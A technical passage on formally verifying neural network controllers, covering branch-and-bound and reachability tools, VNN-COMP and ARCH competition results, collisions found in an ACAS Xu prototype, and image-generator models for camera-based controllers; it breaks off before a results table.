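c = −0.5 max(0, r) + max(0, r − 8)

for a closing speed r between −4 and 12 m/s. Intervals give a range of −6 to +4 m/s², which is useless for showing that c stays below 0.1. Linear relaxation replaces the last term by its upper line, (r + 4)/4, and max(0, r) by its lower line, αr. The best choice of α is 0.5, and the bound is then c ≤ 1. That is better, but still not a proof.

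We now split the box at r = 0. In the lower half, both neurons are off, so c is 0. In the upper half, max(0, r) is r and the upper line for the last term becomes r/3, so c ≤ −r/2 + r/3 = −r/6, which is never positive. Together, the two halves prove the property, so we don't need to check all eight patterns.

If the engineer extends the box to r = 20, the proof fails. For r between 12 and 20, both neurons are on and c = 0.5r − 8, which reaches +2 at r = 20. The tool reports this input as a counterexample, which reveals the fault that full MC/DC coverage missed.

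Branch-and-bound splits a problem into pieces, bounds each piece and discards those already proved. The tool α,β-CROWN, the subject of Li and colleagues' tutorial, combines this method with linear relaxation. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool tunes to get the tightest bound, and the β stands for a technique that includes the conditions created by each split in the calculation. The tool can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

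Splitting the input ranges produces many pieces even for a controller with few inputs. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into ten makes 100,000 pieces. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same cuts would make 10³⁰⁷² pieces. For larger networks, tools therefore tend to split on neurons, treating a neuron as on in one piece and off in the other. This can produce up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, where n counts only the neurons whose state the computed bounds don't settle.

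### What the tools achieved in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven tools in the ranking. The contest had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants voted to include, and 9 extended ones. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for a benchmark were generally supposed to total at most six hours. The tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

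α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It settled 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 regular questions, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The average hides large differences, which a selection of its results from Kaulen and colleagues makes visible:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
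| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
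| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Results on the control benchmarks were good. The tool settled every question in the first four rows, and several other tools did nearly as well on collision avoidance and taxiing. Only α,β-CROWN has a result for the drone controller, and its team proposed that benchmark. It settled 91% of the questions in the power-grid benchmark, where networks predict how to run generators within their limits.

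The results on the image benchmarks are less encouraging, but tools had only 100 seconds per question for the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, while a company seeking a certificate could let a tool run for weeks. The organisers of those two benchmarks had also removed the questions that a simple method could answer, so the share of questions answered doesn't show how often a tool would succeed on an ordinary image.

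Wrong answers matter more than undecided ones, because a false "proved" could end up as evidence in a safety argument. The organisers scored the 2025 contest twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property exactly when they reran it. The tools had 62 wrong or unsupported answers on the regular benchmarks under this rule, and SobolBox, which relies on sampling and offers no guarantees, produced 55 of them. The second rule tolerated a deviation of one millionth to allow for rounding differences between machines, and the total rose to 495. SobolBox had 437, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT 2. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

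The choice of rule could reverse a tool's ranking. NNV claimed 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 questions and came first under the strict rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and it came last. In another benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of the 50 questions, so any claimed proof is wrong. CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12, and both still received points for them under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed this benchmark too.

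Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but they can directly check a claim that none exists only if the verification tool also writes out a proof that a simpler program can verify. Kaulen and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal for the contest. Until tools provide them, an assessor has to trust the verification tool, a large program that may contain bugs.

The 2026 contest, whose results the organisers presented on 24 July, had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 questions and an average time limit of about two and a half minutes per question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first again. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude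 Code. Building tools this way makes independent checks on their answers more important.

The organisers changed the rule on counterexamples again. A tool no longer loses points for a counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample can't be used to declare another tool's proof wrong. One of the new benchmarks covers adaptive cruise control, with a single network and 50 questions. Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

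### The gap in size

VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in both contests. The controllers that tools have verified over a substantial part of their inputs are much smaller. The five-layer cruise-control network from the ARCH competition has about 1,800 parameters. The aircraft taxiing network has 203,000, including those of a second network that generates the camera images.

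Networks that steer real machines were once in this range. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016) describes an Nvidia network with about 250,000 parameters that steered a car. Newer networks are far larger. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024) presents a network with 7 billion parameters that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. It is about 50 times the size of VGGNet-16 and 34,000 times the size of the taxiing network. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 (2025) also has billions of parameters.

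Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGGNet-16, but left 75 of 200 undecided for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, which are also used to build large robot and driving models, contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers made their transformers shallow and narrow to make verification more feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For another benchmark, the same team replaced the main part of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. Even the modest success rates on these benchmarks therefore come from networks unsuitable for use in a car.

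The large number for VGGNet-16 is also a poor measure of what the tool proved. Each of the 18 questions is whether limited changes to certain pixels in a single photograph can alter its label, and in the easiest question only one pixel changes.

### Why most proofs cover only small changes

Most of the image benchmarks use a property called local robustness. For a given image x, the tool has to show that the network gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

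|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Engineers can write this property down, unlike a requirement on all images that show a car. A person labels one image and assumes that it still shows a car after tiny changes to the pixels. The test is worth running because networks sometimes fail it. For the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN found a permitted change that altered the label in 43 of 45 cases, and it proved robustness in none of the cases.

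Small boxes are also easier to verify. If the inputs barely change, most neurons stay either on or off throughout the box, and the tool has to split only the few that switch. As ε grows, more neurons can switch, the straight lines fit less well, and the number of pieces multiplies.

The boxes are tiny compared with what a safety requirement has to cover. In the vision transformer benchmark, each pixel value may change by one step on a scale of 256, so the box includes three of the 256 levels for each of 3,072 values. That is less than one part in 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ of all possible images. Most of the rest are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can specify exactly which images a camera could record, so adding more boxes doesn't produce a proof that covers "all images of a road".

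The MetaRoom benchmark uses more realistic changes, those caused by moving an indoor robot's camera. Examples of the movements covered are 10 micrometres and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A car at 30 m/s travels 10 micrometres in a third of a microsecond. Covering one metre of forward movement in a single unchanging scene would take 50,000 such ranges, and the proofs would still not cover rain or a different street.

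This problem is less severe for controllers with a few numerical inputs, because a box can cover their whole operating range. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that the collision-avoidance networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The safety-certificate benchmark requires its properties to hold for every state in the permitted range, and its designers point out that most other benchmarks don't. To make these proofs useful, they had to build the plant's equations into the network that the tool analyses.

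A property proved about the network alone, without a model of the plant, may be too weak to ensure safety even if it holds for every input. For example, a network that always outputs zero would satisfy the property proved for the three-neuron controller, but a car it controlled would rear-end any car ahead that slowed down.

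## Proving that the controller and the plant are safe together

A proof that rules out collisions has to cover the plant as well as the network. The standard method is reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set (every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states) and checks whether it contains any unsafe states.

### Pushing a set of states around the loop

Reachability analysis follows all the starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows one at a time. For the cruise control, the starting set is a box with a range for each of the six state variables, which allows gaps from 79 to 100 m. The tool first bounds the commands the network could output over the whole box, using the methods that work for a network by itself. It then works out the set of states the two cars could be in 0.1 s later, for any state in the box and any command within those bounds.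 The tool repeats both steps on each new set, and fifty rounds cover the required 5 s. Because the cars also move between commands, the tool has to enclose every state they pass through throughout each round.

Exact reachable sets often have complicated, curved shapes, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the proof fails, but the system may still be safe because the unsafe state may be unreachable.

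### How the error grows

The extra states are a nuisance in a single step and can ruin a proof over many. Take a plant and a controller that each fit on one line:

x⁺ = x + u,  u = −0.5x

Here x⁺ is the state one step later. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If it starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

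A tool that stores only intervals has x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it computes that their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because the tool doesn't track how u depends on x. The sum could reach 1.5 only if x were 1 while u was 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 when x is 1. At the next step the range grows to ±2.25, and after ten steps it is ±1.5¹⁰, or about ±58, so the proof fails even though the actual system settles almost at once.

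Splitting the starting range helps a lot with a network by itself but helps little here, because each piece also becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. If we cut the range into 58 pieces, each piece is as wide after ten steps as the whole range was at the start. Cutting the ranges of 12 state variables this finely would make about 10²¹ pieces.

It is better to preserve the link between x and u. One way is to use a zonotope, a set whose variables are written in terms of shared unknowns. In the example, x = s and u = −0.5s, with s between −1 and 1, so the tool computes their sum as exactly 0.5s. A real network doesn't follow a straight line, so the tool adds an error term, such as u = −0.5s + e with e between −0.05 and 0.05. If r is the state's largest distance from zero, each step changes r to 0.5r + 0.05. The range then shrinks towards ±0.1 instead of zero, which is good enough for most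 purposes.

The leading tools all use versions of this idea. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the unknowns, so they can describe curved sets. CROWN-Reach extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. Both it and JuliaReach describe the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that covers the error.

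None of these methods keeps every link indefinitely. Each round adds new error terms, and a tool usually has to merge some of them to keep the calculation manageable. Rotation is a common problem. Suppose the plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool draws an upright box around the result. Each new box has sides √2 times as long as the last, so after ten steps the sides are 32 times their original length, although the true set hasn't changed size. Unstable plants, such as an inverted pendulum, are worse because they amplify all small differences, including the tool's errors.

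### What undecidability rules out

Many cyber-physical systems are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a change of gear or of controller. Theorists showed in the 1990s that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given state. This is because a hybrid system can imitate a computer, with variables that store the contents of its memory and switches that carry out its instructions. Whether the system reaches a certain state then depends on whether the computer's program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program.

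This limit is more severe than NP-completeness. With unlimited time, a tool could settle any question about an isolated ReLU network by checking every on-off pattern, but even unlimited time isn't enough for hybrid systems in general.

Because the problem is undecidable, no tool can always finish with the right answer for every plant, controller and requirement. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, as are tools that sometimes return "unknown". Verification is also easier when the requirement has a time limit. If the network uses ReLUs and the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps, only finitely many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs can occur in a fixed number of steps, so a tool could in principle compute the exact reachable set. But a proof that covers the first 5 s doesn't establish safety after that, unless the engineer also shows that the system is back inside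 its starting set by the end of those 5 s.

### What four tools could prove in 2026

All the requirements in the 2026 ARCH competition have a time limit, from 0.4 to 40 s. The 12 benchmarks are small in other ways too. None has more than 12 state variables, and no network has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Several benchmarks come in more than one instance, with different controllers or starting speeds. The four tools obtained these results:

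| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Refuting an instance counts as a success because the tool has found a real violation. The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never conflicted. Together, the tools settled 22 of the 23 instances, though they settled one of those only for a smaller starting set than the benchmark specifies.

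All four tools proved the cruise control's requirement, each taking between 0.1 and 3.2 s. This case was easy because the cars' equations are almost linear, the time limit is short, and the requirement leaves metres to spare.

Other results depended heavily on the size of the starting set. In the quadrotor benchmark, a network has to bring a small drone to a target height and hold it there. The drone has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere within ±0.4. CORA proved that the network meets the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach couldn't prove it until its developers narrowed the six ranges to ±0.004, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

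CORA's 14 proofs also include one for a reduced version of the CartPole benchmark, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut all four starting ranges to 40% of their width, which left 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach left the full problem undecided. The controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so the tool has to analyze 500 control steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the over-approximation worse.

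Spacecraft docking, the problem on which CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", remained unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error, because the spacecraft can start 99 m away, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, at up to 0.396 m/s. An error of 7 mm/s in the over-approximation is enough to spoil the proof at the start. JuliaReach did prove the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which raises the smallest initial margin to about 0.2 m/s.

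Some of the settled instances answer a narrower question than the original one. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark requires safety for every permitted pilot response. If the pilot has up to three choices each second for ten seconds, there can be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of choices. The tools considered only pilots who always pick the middle acceleration or always pick the worst, so they didn't prove safety for a pilot who mixes the two.

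The results from immrax concern slightly different systems because it can only analyse a network that updates its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command until the next one is due. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its requirement when the command changes every 0.05 s, but the pendulum violated it under continuous updates in a simulation by immrax's developers. The competition report is also inconsistent about immrax's result for a benchmark on controlling a rotating body. Its table lists the requirement as refuted, but its text describes it as proved, which matches the other three tools' results.

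Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, in which five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks, unchanged from 2024. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same instances as before. They mainly got faster. JuliaReach, for example, needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for one double-pendulum controller. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer plants in future rounds, although the tools haven't yet settled all of the current, smaller benchmarks.

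### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The most instructive closed-loop study concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Katz and colleagues studied these networks, which have 300 neurons each, and the VNN-COMP contest still uses them. A typical open-loop property is that the network advises a turn when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead.

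Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. Once a second, ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use. That network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds. A near collision means the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

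Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows the advice exactly and at once, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line. A real system has to cope with harder conditions, but one that fails under ideal conditions can't be safe in general.

One method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, a step called quantization. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one instead of having to bound the network's behavior. The network's size and type hardly matter, but the number of values in each input does. Five values are manageable, but the pixels of a camera image would not be.

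The analysis runs backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell and each possible last piece of advice, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would really have given that advice.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which means that the cell can't be reached, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In that case, the rounded system has a path from a normal start to a collision.

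A path of the second kind might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they halved the grid spacing and tried again.

The search began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells to check. It never had to finish, because it found a collision that also happened with the original networks, usually in less than a minute.

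In one example, the drone is slow and the intruder comes into range from far away. The system advises a turn immediately, but the drone doesn't get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so it can act earlier. But lack of time can't explain every such failure. If a drone flying at 100 feet per second meets an intruder flying head-on at 1,200, it has about 46 seconds after the intruder comes into range. In that time, turning at 3 degrees per second, it could move more than 3,000 feet to one side.

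In another, more worrying example, the intruder is coming up from behind, and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. The collision-avoidance system tells the drone to turn, and the turn takes it back into that path. Without the system, there would have been no collision. In a third case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees, so the network receives a very different number for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

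None of these collisions contradicts the open-loop proofs, because a turn can satisfy the property and still be too late or in the wrong direction.

### Why simulation had missed so much

Developers had earlier tested the networks by simulating 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those simulations couldn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions. They were also meant to measure whether the system reduced the overall number of near collisions, and a system can do that while still causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

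For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under their own ideal assumptions, with random starting states. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. When the aircraft started at different heights and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs. At least 93 of those 100 batches therefore contained no collisions, so a tester who ran only one batch would probably have seen none.

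The simulations were also misleading about which encounters were dangerous. In simulated collisions at the same height, the drone averaged 133 feet per second and never exceeded 452, so a tester might have concluded that only slow drones were at risk. The backward search found such a collision with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the fastest drone in a simulated collision flew at 343 feet per second, but the search found a collision at 964.

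These rates do not estimate real-world risk, because Bak and Tran sampled speeds and angles uniformly from the operating range, and real traffic is not uniform. The comparison does show how easily a large random test can miss failures that a systematic search finds in a minute.

### The speed range that Bak and Tran could prove safe

Because many of the collisions involved a slow drone, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. This time the proof succeeded, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, a range that includes the collision at 964 feet per second.

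The proof is a technical achievement, but it covers little of practical use. 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, and the networks are supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards. The proof also applies only to the system with the rounding step, so an engineer relying on it would have to build that step into the product. Bak and Tran suggest this could be attractive for certification, though performance would be slightly worse. Finally, the proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 s, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could close this gap by enlarging the sets.

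The method is nonetheless much faster than its predecessors. An earlier study of a similar system with smaller networks and fixed speeds for both aircraft took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger system safe in 61 s, or at most about two processor-hours on their server.

The networks come from an early research prototype, so the collisions are not evidence that any later or deployed version of ACAS Xu is unsafe. But verification specialists had analysed these networks for years, mostly one decision at a time.

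### Working from both ends

Bak and Tran could work backwards without approximation because their plant is linear between decisions and the rounding turns the network into a finite list. For a nonlinear plant and an unrounded network, the backward step is harder than the forward one. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions, computing the reachable set forwards for most of the time limit and covering the last few steps backwards from the unsafe states or the goal.

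The two kinds of requirement need opposite approximations. To show that the system avoids the unsafe states, FABRIC computes a set containing every state that might lead to one and checks that the forward set doesn't overlap with it. To show that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a set containing only states that are certain to lead there, and the whole forward set has to fit inside it. If this second set were too large, the proof would be invalid, so any approximation error has to make it smaller.

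Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on three ARCH benchmarks, each with networks of half, equal and double the original number of neurons. It helped most with a simplified car that has to drive to a target. For the largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s, while FABRIC took 385 s to prove that the car reaches the target and 409 s to prove that it avoids the unsafe states. Each FABRIC run was therefore more than seven times faster, but forward analysis checks both properties in one run. The two FABRIC runs together were 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than forward analysis, depending on the network.

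FABRIC did not help overall on the other two benchmarks. For a cart on a spring (TORA), forward analysis takes 2 to 3 s, and adding backward analysis only increases the work. For the rotating body, FABRIC was up to 1.75 times as fast as forward analysis at proving that the system avoids the unsafe states, but slower at proving that it reaches the goal, and the two proofs together took up to twice as long. The user also has to choose how many steps to analyze backwards, which was 3 out of 50 in the car example. The method works only for ReLU networks and discrete-time plants.

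### Branch-and-bound for the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses the loss of links between steps more directly. Its tool, CLIPPER, treats the whole run as one long calculation, with a copy of the network and a copy of the plant for every step. CLIPPER encloses the plant's nonlinear equations between linear bounds, much as α,β-CROWN does with a ReLU, and can then carry linear bounds back through all the steps to the starting state. In the example with u = −0.5x, this would preserve the cancellation between x and u at every step.

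When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem either on a neuron, as open-loop tools do, or on the range of a state variable at any step. Splitting on a state variable lets it target the step where the bounds become loose, instead of dividing the starting set and repeating the whole run for each piece. With the same number of splits, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start. CLIPPER first tries a faster method that keeps only a box at each step, and uses the linked calculation where that fails.

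On 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH competition, CLIPPER solved 10, CORA eight and immrax seven. Four of the 12 requirements don't hold, and a tool was counted as solving those if it computed the reachable set. Of the eight that may hold, CLIPPER proved six. It took 0.5 s for the cruise control, against 60 s for CORA, but CORA was faster on the simplified car and on two navigation tasks. In those problems the vehicle's changing heading rotates the set of states, and CLIPPER loses precision because it reports each set as an axis-aligned box. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools compared with it could prove the quadrotor or docking requirements.

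CLIPPER also requires discrete time, so its developers replaced each plant with a stepwise version, which assumes that the state keeps changing at its current rate until the next step. This approximation can change whether a requirement holds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single-pendulum requirement and two of the TORA requirements in continuous time, but CLIPPER's developers list all three as false for the stepwise versions. TORA's step is 0.5 s long. A cart on a frictionless spring, left alone, swings with constant amplitude, but in the stepwise version the amplitude grows by 12% at every step and triples within 5 s.

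## What a proof about a model leaves out

Stepwise and continuous equations are only models of a plant, and a real cart follows neither exactly. A proof applies to the real system only if the model allows for everything the system might do. The system can differ from the model in its physics, its sensor readings, its operating conditions and the computer that runs the controller.

### Errors in the plant model

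Engineers usually allow for modelling errors by adding an unknown disturbance w to the equations and proving the requirement for every w up to some limit W. The cruise-control benchmark, for example, has no hills. On a slope, gravity adds to the acceleration a:

v̇ = a + w,  |w| ≤ W

After t seconds, this disturbance can have changed the car's speed by up to Wt and its position by up to Wt²/2. The required gap, 10 m + 1.4 s × speed, also grows as the car speeds up. Together, these effects can reduce the margin by up to

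Wt²/2 + 1.4Wt

After 5 s, that comes to 19.5 m for every 1 m/s² of W. Suppose the follower is going downhill, the lead car is already on level road, and the controller does not react. Without the slope, the final margin would be about 15 m. A 2% slope adds about 0.2 m/s² and reduces the margin by about 4 m, so the requirement still holds. A 10% slope adds about 1 m/s² and reduces the margin by more than 15 m, so the requirement fails. A good controller would brake and reduce the loss, but the tool has to establish that from its bounds on the network.

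If the engineer proves the requirement for W = 0.2 and a customer then drives down a 10% slope, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the car. A very large W would cover the slope, but the reachable set grows with W, so the proof may fail for a controller that is safe on every road the car will use. The engineer has to justify the choice of W with measurements of brakes, tyres, loads and roads, so even a formal proof depends partly on experiments.

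A model may also be accurate in only part of the system's operating range. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to verify neural networks that steer a small racing car. Their plant model is accurate below about 5 m/s, and they fixed the throttle so the car reached only about 2.4 m/s. The same car can reach 40 mph (18 m/s), and at that speed its tyres may slip in ways the model leaves out.

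### Why a camera has no equation

The racing car measures distances with a laser scanner (LiDAR), which is fairly easy to model. If a wall is a distance d away, a ray at an angle α from the shortest line to the wall measures d / cos α. In a hallway with known walls, an engineer can calculate every reading from the car's position and heading.

A camera image depends not only on position and heading but also on the sun, wet tarmac, worn paint, a dirty lens and passing vehicles. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that no interpretable equation turns a physical state into an image.

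Researchers therefore often replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. (This is a different Katz from the one who developed Reluplex.) A camera on the wing supplies images, which software shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these, the controller's network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A simple formula then gives the steering angle:

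φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The image generator works in the opposite direction, taking p, θ and two extra numbers and outputting an image. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The researchers first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They then trained a simpler network, which verification tools could handle more easily, to copy the generator.

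Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The researchers divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator's 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200 m stretch of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. They also shrank the set of images covered by the proof by narrowing the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range.

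Katz and colleagues checked how well the generator covered the training images by computing the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator could produce. This check showed that an alternative generator had learned to produce only views between the centreline dashes. The distances were much smaller for the generator they chose, but they note that it is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly. The proof may therefore not cover any of the training images. The proof is useful in practice only if the controller responds almost identically to almost identical images, which would need its own proof.

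Researchers disagree about whether an image generator should take extra numbers as input besides the state. Geng and colleagues remove them because they have no physical meaning, so engineers have to give them wide ranges, which produce images no real camera would take. Across four simulated tasks, their generator matched the camera better than a GAN and gave bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But it outputs exactly one image for each state, so it can't represent a change in the light.

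*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead ties each extra number to a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The paper also improves the verification procedure. On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images from an existing GAN, the best earlier tool had left 38% of the starting states undecided, and the new procedure settled all of them. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it settled over 80% with the new image model. The settled states include those from which the car fails.

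This is progress on the computation, but the guarantee still depends on how faithful the image model is, and the researchers trained theirs on simulated images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids a trained generator by describing uncertain observations as geometric changes to an image. This is more realistic than independent noise in each pixel, but it doesn't cover fog or glare, which are not geometric changes.

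### Bounding the error in the estimated state

An engineer can also leave images out of the proof altogether and assume only that the estimated state x̂ is close to the true state x:

x̂ = x + e,  |e| ≤ E

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to the taxiing aircraft, with a different steering formula. They measured the network's errors on a test set of simulated images and chose E to contain a given percentage of them. For an E containing 99.68% of the errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 s under any sequence of errors in E. For an E containing 99.7%, the worst sequence takes the aircraft off the runway.

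The proof requires every error during the 20 s to stay within the limits, so a coverage of 99.68% is weaker than it sounds. If the camera takes 10 images a second and the errors are independent, the probability that all 200 errors stay within the limits is 0.9968²⁰⁰, or 53%. One large error would rarely push a slow aircraft off the runway, but a long run of large errors in the same direction could. Large errors are likely to come in runs because consecutive images look alike.

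Wider error limits make the proof more conservative, but the engineer can sometimes change the controller to compensate. Lin and colleagues tried other values for the two constants in the steering formula and found some that keep the aircraft safe at 99.7%. In a second example, a lunar rover's position error grows in the dark by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction. They computed how long the rover could safely drive before switching on its headlights, which reset the error but use a lot of energy.

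### A verified racing car in a real hallway

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers collected their data and those in which the system operates. It can undermine any error limit based on test data. Suppose the test data come from ordinary daylight, where 0.32% of errors exceed the limit, but 20% exceed it when the sun is low. If the aircraft spends 5% of its time in low sun, the overall share is 0.95 × 0.32% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.3%, about four times the share in the test set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists poor performance outside the training conditions among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot controllers.

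The racing car is an unusually clear case because Ivanov and colleagues tested the controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The car had to drive for 7 s, including a right-angle turn, without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. They trained 12 controllers, each using 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays, and tried to verify all 12 with a tool called Verisig, which succeeded for seven. Each proof took roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time, only about a tenth of which was spent on the network. Most of the difficulty came from the models of the plant and especially the sensor, because Verisig has to consider every wall that each ray might hit.

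The researchers drove each controller 10 times with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and 10 times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 m away. Adding up their results gives:

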